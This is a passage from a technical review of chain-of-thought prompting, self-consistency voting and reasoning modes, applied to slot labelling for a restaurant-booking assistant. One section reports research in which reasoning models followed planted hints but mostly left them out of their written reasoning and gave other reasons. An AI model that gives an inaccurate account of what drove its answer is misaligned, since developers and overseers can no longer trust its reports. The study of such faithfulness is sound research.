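The first few chains bring most of the gain. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10. *Escape Sky-High Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same pattern with GPT-4 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Accuracy was 50.4 percent with one chain, 58.9 percent with 16 and 60.3 percent with 64.

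### Other ways to use forty outputs

A plain count gives every chain equal weight, however probable it is. When Wang and colleagues added up the chains' probabilities instead, PaLM's score on GSM8K fell from 74.4 percent to 59.9. A chain's probability is a product over all its tokens, so longer chains tend to have lower probabilities and short ones dominate the total. After a correction for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1 percent, almost the same as the count, because the corrected probabilities were all very similar and barely separated good chains from bad ones. Averaging the corrected probabilities for each answer, rather than adding them, lowered the score to 22.1 percent. An average doesn't reflect how many chains agree, which seems to be the useful information.

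Beam search is an older technique that keeps the few most probable partial texts at every step. With UL2 on AQuA, the top result of ten beams was right 16.1 percent of the time, a vote over the ten beams 21.2 percent, and a vote over ten sampled chains 25.3 percent. Beams tend to resemble one another, so voting over them helps less than voting over more varied chains. However, UL2 is a weak model, and on MultiArith the three methods were within about a point of each other.

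Another option is to vary the prompt and take one temperature-zero chain from each version. Voting over 40 different orders of the exemplars gave PaLM 59.6 percent on GSM8K, and voting over 40 different sets of prompts gave 58.9 percent. Both are far below the 74.4 percent from 40 sampled chains with a single prompt. All three methods use 40 chains, so extra computation can't explain the difference, which apparently comes from the variety that sampling introduces within the chains. Mixing models did worse still, with PaLM and LaMDA together scoring 36.9 percent, well below PaLM alone.

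### Language tasks on which one chain hurt

Some tasks in the self-consistency experiments are closer to labelling than to arithmetic. In e-SNLI and RTE, the model is given two sentences and labels whether the second follows from the first. For example, it does not follow from "Children smiling and waving at camera" that the kids are frowning. On both tasks, PaLM did worse with one chain of thought than with direct prompting, but it did better than direct prompting when the answer was chosen by a vote over several chains.

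A few months later, the same researchers tried more tasks of this sort in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The last four rows come from that paper.

| Task | Decision | Direct | One chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | Same | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| BoolQ, with passage | Yes or no, from a passage | 89.7 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
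| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 82.7 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| SST-2 | Is a film comment positive or negative? | 94.6 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 84.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 |

Voting improved on the single chain in every row. On e-SNLI, RTE and BoolQ, it more than recovered what the single chain had lost relative to direct prompting, so most other chains must have avoided many of the single chain's errors. On the other three tasks, the vote stayed about 3 to 5 points below direct prompting. The follow-up suggests, without testing this, that similar questions and answers may have been common in PaLM's training data, so that recall worked well and having to explain got in the way.

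The gains over direct prompting are less impressive than they look. The RTE test set here has only 277 pairs, so a 1.5-point gain is four pairs. More importantly, direct prompting generates one answer, while the vote uses 40 chains and probably hundreds of times as many generated tokens. Without equal computation, the comparison can't show that chains of thought are the best use of that computation on these tasks.

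Sampling the direct answer 40 times and voting would probably not have changed much. When the label is short and no chain comes before it, direct prompting already returns the most probable answer, and the vote would nearly always give the same one. A fairer baseline would vary the direct prompt, for instance by reordering the exemplars, and vote over those answers. The published tables compare voting over chains only with a single direct answer.

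*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies on five datasets, taking compute into account, and found voting over chains of thought remarkably competitive. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that repeated sampling beat two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, when all used the same number of tokens. These results support using voting rather than more complicated methods, but they don't settle whether to use chains at all for a simple labelling decision.

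### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The share of chains that reach the winning answer can also be a rough measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that this share was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating a low share as a warning. For example, an assistant could ask the user to confirm a booking when its chains give different answers.

Later tests on harder questions were less encouraging. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, 50 per question. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Agreement always correlated positively with correctness, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the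 majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time.

Those prompts didn't ask for a chain of thought. Ding tested the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with both kinds of prompt, and among its high-agreement answers, 39 percent were wrong without a chain and 28 percent with one. So chains may make agreement somewhat more informative, but an answer that gets 80 percent of the votes still doesn't have an 80 percent chance of being right.

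Agreement between chains is misleading when they share an error, as in the second invented vote on Henry's trip. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens by drawing 64 chains for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. On most of these questions the model's most common answer was wrong, and voting made that answer more likely to win. The level of agreement didn't show which questions to leave out of the vote, since the winning answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time even where Qwen's chains agreed most.

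Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same parameters, on five sets of questions. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 65 percent of the time without reasoning and 77 percent with it. The model was also right more often with reasoning on, so most chains were wrong on about 2.7 times fewer questions, which roughly offset the increase in matching errors.

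In labelling, the options are few and a model's biases can lead every chain to the same wrong answer, which voting can't correct. If a model always splits "tomorrow at seven" into a date and a time, forty chains will agree on the split even when the dataset labels the phrase as a single slot.

Evidence conflicts on whether weighting votes by a model's confidence helps. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 512 chains per question, kept the 10 percent with the most confident endings and took a weighted vote. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0 to 99.9 percent on the 2025 AIME, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. On another competition, the same setting raised a smaller DeepSeek model from 69.6 to 83.9 percent but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9 to 88.9 percent. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model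 and dataset with eight chains per question, and none reliably beat the plain count. Confidence may help more when there are hundreds of chains to choose from.

### Cutting the cost

Sampling forty chains generates about forty times as many tokens as sampling one. Li and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-4 on the whole MATH dataset with 64 chains per problem at about $2,000. Voting is more expensive with reasoning models because they generate longer chains. According to Fu and colleagues, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 68 to 82 percent took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens.

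Li and colleagues proposed drawing five chains at a time (eight for MATH) and stopping as soon as all the answers in a batch are the same. If that never happens, the method continues to the usual 40 or 64 chains and counts all the votes. Any answer other than the model's most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so a batch of five will agree on it at most 1 time in 32, and a batch of eight at most 1 time in 256. Stopping early therefore rarely changes the result of the vote, but that result can still be wrong.

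With early stopping, GPT-4 used an average of 8 chains instead of 40 on GSM8K, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent. On MATH it used 42 of 64. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, used 62 of 64 on MATH because its chains almost never agreed. Part of the saving on GSM8K came from 40 chains being more than GPT-4 needed, since an ordinary vote over 8 chains scored 89.1 percent. Early stopping had a clearer advantage with GPT-3.5, scoring 85.7 percent with about 15 chains on average, compared with 84.8 percent for an ordinary vote of that size.

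Stopping early saves tokens but can take longer, because each batch has to finish before the next begins. Sultan and Astudillo (2025), in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency*, instead ran all the chains in parallel and pruned them at intervals. Each pruning keeps a smaller group of chains that together contain every token used so far, favouring chains to which the model gives a high probability, and drops the rest. In many cases this saved 10 to 35 percent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Fu and colleagues stop a chain when the model's confidence falls below a threshold set by 16 initial chains, and report token savings of up to 84.7 percent. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches the chains from a shared beginning, and used 7 to 30 percent fewer tokens with similar accuracy.

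For an easy task, using a single chain is cheapest. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that sampling 15 chains raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 98 to 99.6 percent, at about 15 times the cost. The study was small and used a second model, rather than a vote count, to pick the most consistent answer, so the numbers may not carry over exactly to ordinary self-consistency.

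### When answers can't be counted

Counting votes requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the method to questions whose answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, though they note that a good test of whether two texts agree would extend it. A single intent label is easy to compare, but a complete set of slots is harder because an exact match would count two outputs as different answers even if they agreed on three of four slots.

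In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) replaced the vote count with another call to the model. They put all the sampled responses, usually eight, into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. In one example, each response gives a different list of names. The model picks the response whose names appear most often in the others, which is roughly what one would want for slot labelling.

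Where ordinary voting was possible, universal self-consistency gave similar results. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 85.7 percent with one response at temperature zero, 90.4 with a vote and 90.2 with universal self-consistency. The method also helped with free-form answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of PaLM 2-L's answers rated truthful rose from 62.1 to 67.7 percent. The gain was small for summaries of government reports. There, asking for the most detailed response worked better than asking for the most consistent one, at least as measured by word overlap with a reference summary.

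Models are imperfect at this kind of counting. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 responses instead of 8, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt and to counting mistakes. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) points out that the selection step also takes extra time and can introduce its own biases.

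Universal self-consistency also has to return one of the sampled responses unchanged, so it can't combine the right date from one response with the right time from another. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, avoid this restriction by having a model read several descriptions of the pattern in a visual puzzle and write one program that draws on all of them. They can then check the program by running it on the puzzle's solved examples, but a new booking request comes with no such check.

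## When reasoning steps help: comparisons across kinds of task

The experiments of 2022 suggested that chains of thought help much more with arithmetic than with questions about everyday language, but they covered only a few models. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, checked the pattern on a much larger scale. They collected results from 110 papers and then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. ("CoT" is the usual abbreviation of chain of thought.)

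### What 110 papers reported

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024, one on machine learning and two on language processing. They kept the papers that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct prompting on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts of either kind, they used the best of that kind. They left out self-consistency, outside tools and models fine-tuned to write chains, so each comparison is between one chain and one direct answer.

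Sprague and colleagues found that chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following coin flips), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 percent with chains and 56.1 without. They don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success, because a chain uses much more computation than a direct answer.

A few tasks outside math, symbols and logic also showed large gains, but several of them contain a calculation. In one, the model has to keep count of someone's steps to work out where they end up. In another, it has to answer two separate moral questions and combine the answers. The gains on some other tasks, such as rating the quality of a dialogue, are harder to explain this way.

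The paper doesn't mention slot labelling and gives no separate average for extraction. Its appendix puts named entity recognition and relation extraction in a category called "context-aware QA", along with reading comprehension and questions about tables, so a gain or loss on extraction could easily go unnoticed in the category's average.

### New tests on 20 datasets

The 14 models in the new tests included Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None was a reasoning model. The table gives their average accuracy without exemplars.

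| Kind of task | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries) | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

Sprague and colleagues counted GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as math, and the math gain would probably be larger without it. Every model scored between 18 and 29 percent on these four-option questions with or without chain-of-thought prompting, about what guessing would give. Other researchers have measured much higher scores with similar models, so something may have gone wrong in this test. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 18.5 to 85.4 percent.

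None of the 20 datasets is an extraction task. The closest is probably MuSiQue, where the model must combine several facts into a short answer. The 14 models averaged 63.5 percent on it with direct prompting and 62.4 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, so the test, unlike slot F1, didn't penalise inexact boundaries.

The gain on knowledge questions came mostly from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and a harder version called MMLU Pro. Both include a lot of math. Sprague and colleagues found that questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output accounted for as much as 95 percent of the gain on MMLU.

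That figure is near the top of a wide range. Across the 14 models, the share ranged from 9.8 percent for Llama 2 7B to 100 percent for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62 percent. The gain was still very concentrated, because only about one question in ten was in this group. On MMLU Pro, the median share was about 89 percent, and the group made up roughly 40 percent of the questions. The equals sign is less useful for deciding in advance when to ask for a chain, since it may appear only after the model has written one.

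### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of solving a problem benefits from written steps. They split each problem into planning, which turns the question into a formal description, and execution, which works out the answer from that description. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counted 48 people, which overstated the true number by 20 percent. The plan is a line of Python that divides 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

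The table compares GPT-4o mini's results when it wrote only the answer, wrote a plan first, or passed its plan to a program. GSM8K-Hard has the same kind of problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers, and the last two columns are logic tests.

| What the model does | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deduction) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Writes a plan, then the answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
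| Writes a plan, then works through it | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Writes an ordinary chain of thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Writes a plan for a program to run | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |

On GSM8K, the plan alone added 6.5 points and working through it added another 53, so most of the benefit came from execution. The split is less clear for logic. On ContextHub, the plan alone added 12 of the 19 points gained by planning and then working through the plan.

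Running the plan in a program worked much better for large numbers and for ContextHub, as expected, since programs don't make arithmetic mistakes. It did slightly worse on FOLIO, where a quarter of the plans didn't run and Sprague and colleagues used random guesses for those answers. They conclude that a chain of thought is a "poor (but universal)" substitute for a program.

For the request "Book a table for four at Luigi's tomorrow at seven", the plan is more or less the list of slots, which the developer has already written. To carry it out, the model has to find and copy four short phrases, usually without calculating anything.

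### Why written steps add computation

Theoretical work gives a reason why execution in particular should benefit. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. It processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but no further layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't solve it in a single prediction.

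Writing a token gets around this limit because the result of one pass through the layers becomes part of the input to the next. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can carry out up to about *L* × *T* layers of work in sequence, or 4,000 for 80 layers and 50 tokens. Dots don't help in the same way, because a fully predictable token adds no new information to the next pass.

Coin flips are a simple example. A coin starts heads up. Ann flips it, Ben doesn't, Cara flips it and Dan flips it. A chain of thought can record the state after each person:

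| Person | Flips the coin? | Coin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | tails |
| Ben | no | tails |
| Cara | yes | heads |
| Dan | yes | tails |

If *sₜ* is 0 for heads and 1 for tails after person *t*, and *fₜ* is 1 if that person flips the coin and 0 otherwise, then

$$s_t=(s_{t-1}+f_t)\bmod 2$$

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. Each line of the chain needs only the line before it and one new fact. The work per line stays the same whether there are four people or four hundred. Without a chain, the model has to handle the whole sequence inside its layers.

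The coin-flip task has a shortcut because the order of the flips doesn't matter. If a coin starts heads up and three people flip it, it shows tails because three is odd. A transformer can in principle do this count in a few layers, though it may not learn to. The argument for reasoning steps is stronger for problems with no known shortcut, such as tracking five cups while someone repeatedly swaps them.

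Three papers made this idea precise. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that transformers of fixed depth can't directly solve general arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations unless their size grows enormously with the length of the problem. A model of constant size can solve them if it writes out the steps. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

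In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, also from 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a very short chain adds little, but one whose length grows in proportion to the input is enough for any task of tracking a state that can take a fixed number of values, as with the coin or the cups. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues supported the argument with experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, from 2024. They trained small transformers on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements and found that written steps helped most when the models had few layers.

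These results describe what a network could compute with the right parameters, but training may not find those parameters. The results also have little bearing on short inputs, whose computation may fit within a large model's layers.

### Facts that seldom appear together

Written steps can also help when the calculation is short. Suppose someone asks which currency a restaurant in Trastevere takes. Writers often mention that Trastevere is in Rome, and often mention euros when writing about Rome, but they may seldom mention the district and the currency together. A model that writes "Trastevere is in Rome" can use two associations that are common in its training data instead of one that is rare.

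In probability terms, if *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

The model may know both terms on the right well and still have a poor direct estimate of the left side.

Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman tested when reasoning steps help in *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023), using transformers trained on artificial data. The data described variables that influenced one another, but each training example showed only a few neighbouring ones. For two variables that had never appeared together, the model estimated the relationship more accurately when it first filled in the variables between them. Its direct estimates tended towards the target value's overall frequency. The advantage depended on the training data having this local structure.

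### A prediction for short requests

These arguments suggest that a model with dozens of layers shouldn't need written reasoning steps for slot labelling, though this is a prediction and not an experimental result. In the Luigi's request, the words next to each value mostly determine its label. "Table for" comes before "four", and "at" comes before both the restaurant and the time. The labels also depend on one another, since "seven" makes "four" less likely to be a time, but this dependence is only a step or two long. Phrases like "a table for four" are also common, so the relevant words probably appear together many times in the model's training data.

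Written steps should therefore make little difference to finding ordinary slots. They should help more when the model has to update or convert a value. If the user says "same as last week, but two more people and an hour later", the assistant has to recall last week's booking for four people at seven and change it to six people at eight. Steps should also help with turning "tomorrow" into a weekday, or with a long conversation in which the user changes the booking several times.

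The theory gives no reason to expect reasoning steps to help when the difficulty is an unfamiliar labelling convention, such as treating "tomorrow at seven" as one time range. It does not predict that they will do harm either, although each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Testing the prediction would require measuring slot F1 separately for ordinary spans and converted values, because a pooled score could hide a gain on a few difficult values.

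### Explanations that contradict the text or the answer

All of this assumes that the model writes accurate steps and then uses them. Xi Ye and Greg Durrett tested this assumption in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), using questions about short texts and pairs of sentences. Explanations produced only small to moderate gains in three of the four models they tested, and larger gains in the fourth, text-davinci-002.

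Ye and Durrett also checked whether the explanations contradicted the text or failed to support the model's answer. For the booking request, a chain that mentions "a party of seven" would contradict the text. A chain that correctly calls "seven" the time but ends in party_size=seven would fail to support its answer. They found both faults even in simple tasks where the model only had to repeat relevant facts from the text.

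The faulty explanations were still useful, because an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation agreed with both the text and the answer. Ye and Durrett scored this agreement automatically and used the scores to decide how far to trust each prediction, which improved accuracy on all three of their datasets. A developer could do something similar by checking whether each value named in a chain occurs in the request.

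An explanation can also be consistent and still leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent.

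The rest of the chains gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had apparently caused. Written steps can still affect the answer, and on a long calculation the model may need them to reach it. When choosing between a few labels, the model can pick one without the chain, so a chain that reads well is weaker evidence of why it chose that label. A developer who reads the chain to find out why an assistant chose the wrong slot may be misled.

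### The same model with thinking on and off

Many newer models let the user switch a long chain of thought, usually called thinking, on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the model's parameters. The results suggest that thinking helps with more than equations, but not with every task.

In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two such models on 6,828 multiple-choice questions about science and other topics, such as figures of speech. Thinking raised accuracy from 86.4 to 96.2 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 70.1 to 83.1 percent for Hunyuan-7B. With thinking, Qwen's answers changed from wrong to right on 10.9 percent of the questions and from right to wrong on 1.1 percent, compared with 20.5 and 7.5 percent for Hunyuan.

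They then added notes to the prompt. When all the notes were misleading, for instance defining a paradox as an exaggeration, thinking changed accuracy by only −1 to +5 points. The bad information seems to have removed most of the benefit of thinking. The researchers instead describe thinking as amplifying the harm, because accuracy fell further from its starting point with thinking on. But it also started higher, and in five of the six tests with only misleading notes it stayed above the score without thinking.

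Longer reasoning is less helpful for recalling facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without letting them look anything up, and varied how long the models thought. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at the highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. In one test, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

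Most of the extra errors were on questions that the models had declined to answer when they thought less. In one example, gpt-oss-20b went from suggesting that a researcher "maybe" received an honour in 2005 to being fairly sure of it, and made up supporting details. Two of the 14 models gave fewer wrong answers with more thinking, but mainly because they declined more often. These comparisons are between less and more thinking. According to the same paper, switching thinking on can still help even where further thinking doesn't.

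Zhao, Hooi and Ng explain the limit with a result from information theory:

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c)$$

Here *A* is the right answer, *R̂* the model's final answer, *p̂* the trained model and *c* the prompt. *I* measures how much information one variable contains about another. However many tokens the model writes or chains it samples, its final answer can't contain more information about the right answer than the model and prompt together do, so reasoning steps can only help the model use information it already has.

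On questions that require hard-to-find documents, more thinking improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy only when the model had a search tool. With the tool, accuracy rose from 41.2 to 53.0 percent. Without it, nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 points. An unfamiliar labelling convention is a similar case, because a slot description or an exemplar gives the model information it lacks, as the search tool does. A model that saw the dataset in training may already know the convention.

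Thinking also has mixed effects on tasks about individual letters. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked models to count characters, compare strings and recognise palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on the four easiest tasks, where it was already close to a perfect score. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes depended on how many exemplars the prompt contained:

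| Exemplars in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

With four exemplars, thinking lowered the share of palindromes the model recognised from 90.8 to 77.3 percent and hardly affected its accuracy on other strings. Formatting wasn't the cause, since all the outputs were readable. Checking for a palindrome doesn't require a long series of dependent steps, because each pair of letters can be compared separately. The serial-computation argument would therefore predict no large benefit here, but it doesn't explain the loss.

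One of Larni and colleagues' tasks bears more directly on extraction. The model gets two character positions in a text of 200 to 500 words and must copy everything between them. With four exemplars, the best model got 6.75 percent right, even with thinking. Some extraction datasets record spans as character positions, and a model asked for these would probably struggle similarly. It is safer to let the model copy the phrase and have ordinary software look up its position.

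### More literal readings of "some" and "or"

People often mean more than their words strictly imply. Someone who hears "Some boys play" will usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence would be true even if they all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person who used such a sentence believed "not all", and compared the answers with thinking off and on.

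In 30 of 40 open models, thinking led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" about 39 percent of the time without thinking, and 28 percentage points less often with it. Thinking reduced this rate by 51 points in the larger Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 chose the everyday reading 21 points less often at its highest thinking setting than at its lowest. However, thinking made two versions of DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally, by 9 and 17 points.

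The length of the reasoning also mattered. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 128 tokens, the model chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often than with no reasoning. When they stopped it after 1,024 tokens, the model chose that reading 22 points less often. The model seems to produce the everyday reading early in its reasoning, then drop it after checking what the sentence strictly implies.

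With thinking on, Qwen3-8B was 17.5 points better at interpreting indirect replies to questions and 10.7 points better at figurative language, so thinking didn't make models worse at understanding people in general. Both tasks depend on context, whereas "some" and "or" also have a fixed logical meaning that the model can use instead.

A similar reversal had appeared with older models. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could tell "he realised that" from "he imagined that", since only the first implies that what follows is true. With direct prompting, ChatGPT was biased towards treating what follows as true in both cases. Chain-of-thought prompting reversed this bias for both phrases.

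A literal reading could matter when a user asks a booking assistant for a table "on Friday or Saturday". The user almost certainly wants one table, but the logical "or" also allows two. Kou and colleagues didn't test requests like this, and in their study neither reading was simply wrong. In slot labelling, the annotators decide which reading counts as correct, and they probably followed everyday usage.

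### The instruction and the exemplars

The instruction to think step by step has also become less valuable as developers have trained models to reason by default. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues found that the instruction still helped models without built-in reasoning a little on average, but made them miss some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from it and took about 20 to 80 percent longer. This doesn't show that reasoning itself is useless, because those models already reason without the instruction.

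Part of the benefit may come from the instruction rather than the steps. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models to state the answer immediately and justify it afterwards. Although the justification comes too late to affect the answer, this prompt beat ordinary direct prompting in 84.6 percent of 117 combinations of model and test. They report a mean relative improvement of 15.6 percent, but this makes the gains look larger than they are because many of the starting scores were very low. For example, a rise from 1.4 to 2.9 percent on a competition math test counts as a doubling.

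On GSM8K, the same rewording of the direct prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 11.5 to 13.7 percent, whereas writing the steps first raised it by 67 points in Sprague and colleagues' tests. The steps matter most for arithmetic. For tasks where they add only a point or two, a slight rewording of the direct prompt might help as much.

Reasoning steps can also interfere with what a model learns from exemplars. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), Tianshi Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on nine datasets where the task was to work out a pattern from solved examples and apply it to a new case. The models consistently did better with direct prompting. The researchers propose that models are often bad at putting the pattern into words, and that the written steps place more text between the exemplars and the answer, which weakens the model's ability to pick up the pattern without stating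 it.

This could be a problem when a model has to learn labelling conventions from exemplars. The palindrome results are consistent with it, since thinking helped without exemplars and hurt with them. Some of Sprague and colleagues' results on reading comprehension questions from a law school admission test are also consistent with it. With three exemplars in the prompt, eight of ten models scored lower with chains than without, and the average fell from 70.7 to 67.2 percent. But seven of the ten also scored lower with chains when the prompt had no exemplars, so the exemplars can't be the whole reason.

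Exemplars can also make a chain work. In another of Sprague and colleagues' tests, the model reads a story and decides how to assign people to tasks. The best assignment depends on everyone's skills and how well they work together, so the decisions constrain one another, as they do in structured prediction. Without an exemplar, Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.8 percent with direct prompting and 65.2 percent with a chain. With one exemplar, it scored 63.6 percent with direct prompting and 89.2 percent with a chain. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved just as sharply, but Qwen 2 72B still did worse with a chain. Sprague and colleagues think the exemplar helped by clarifying the complicated last step, in which the model turns the facts in the story into an assignment. An exemplar for slot labelling could similarly show how the dataset labels a phrase like "tomorrow at seven".

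## Slot labelling: reasoning prompts tested on user requests

A model can label most slots from the words next to them, so written steps should add little to slot F1. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 let us check this on requests much like the one for Luigi's. Each compares direct prompting and plain chain-of-thought prompting with a new method built for the task. Both new methods are forms of decomposed prompting, in which the model answers a series of sub-questions chosen by the researchers instead of choosing its own steps as it does in a chain of thought.

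### From a meaning graph to four slots

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CoF-CoT*, sent the model five prompts per request. The name is short for "coarse-to-fine chain of thought", because the model settles the intent of the whole request before it looks at individual phrases. For the Luigi's request, the steps would go roughly like this:

| Step | What the prompt asks for | Likely answer |
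|---|---|---|
| 1 | A graph of the request's meaning | booking → table; table → four people, Luigi's; time → tomorrow, seven |
| 2 | One intent from a list | book_restaurant |
| 3 | Key phrases, copied from the request | four; Luigi's; tomorrow; seven |
| 4 | A slot name from a list for each phrase | party_size; restaurant_name; date; time |
| 5 | The whole result in a fixed notation | book_restaurant with its four slots and values |

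The graph follows a scheme called Abstract Meaning Representation, which links the concepts in a sentence by labelled relations and ignores most differences in grammar. "Book a table for four" and "I'd like to book a table for four people" should get similar graphs, so the later steps start from something more uniform than the user's wording. But the model writes the graph itself and can get it wrong.

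One weakness of step 3 is that its prompt contains the request, the graph and the intent but not the list of slots, so the model has to decide where each phrase starts and ends before it knows which slots exist. Step 4 only names the phrases and can't join them. In MTOP, one of the two datasets in the study, a request for a reminder to message Mike "at 7pm tonight" has a single date-time slot containing all three words. By that convention, the Luigi's request would probably need one slot for the whole time expression, and a model that had picked out "tomorrow" and "seven" separately in step 3 would get both wrong.

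### Small gains on slots, large gains on intents

Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model then widely used in ChatGPT. MTOP has 78 kinds of slot and 117 intents, while the other dataset, MASSIVE, has 55 kinds of slot and 60 intents. The researchers drew three test sets of 200 requests from each dataset. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the three sets for prompts without exemplars.

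| Prompt | MTOP, slot F1 | MTOP, intent accuracy | MASSIVE, slot F1 | MASSIVE, intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 21.84 ± 2.83 | 31.50 ± 1.80 | 33.24 ± 3.34 | 72.50 ± 4.58 |
| Chain of thought | 22.40 ± 1.61 | 31.83 ± 2.02 | 36.32 ± 1.94 | 71.83 ± 2.57 |
| Five steps | 23.47 ± 4.09 | 57.67 ± 2.75 | 38.66 ± 3.25 | 89.00 ± 2.29 |

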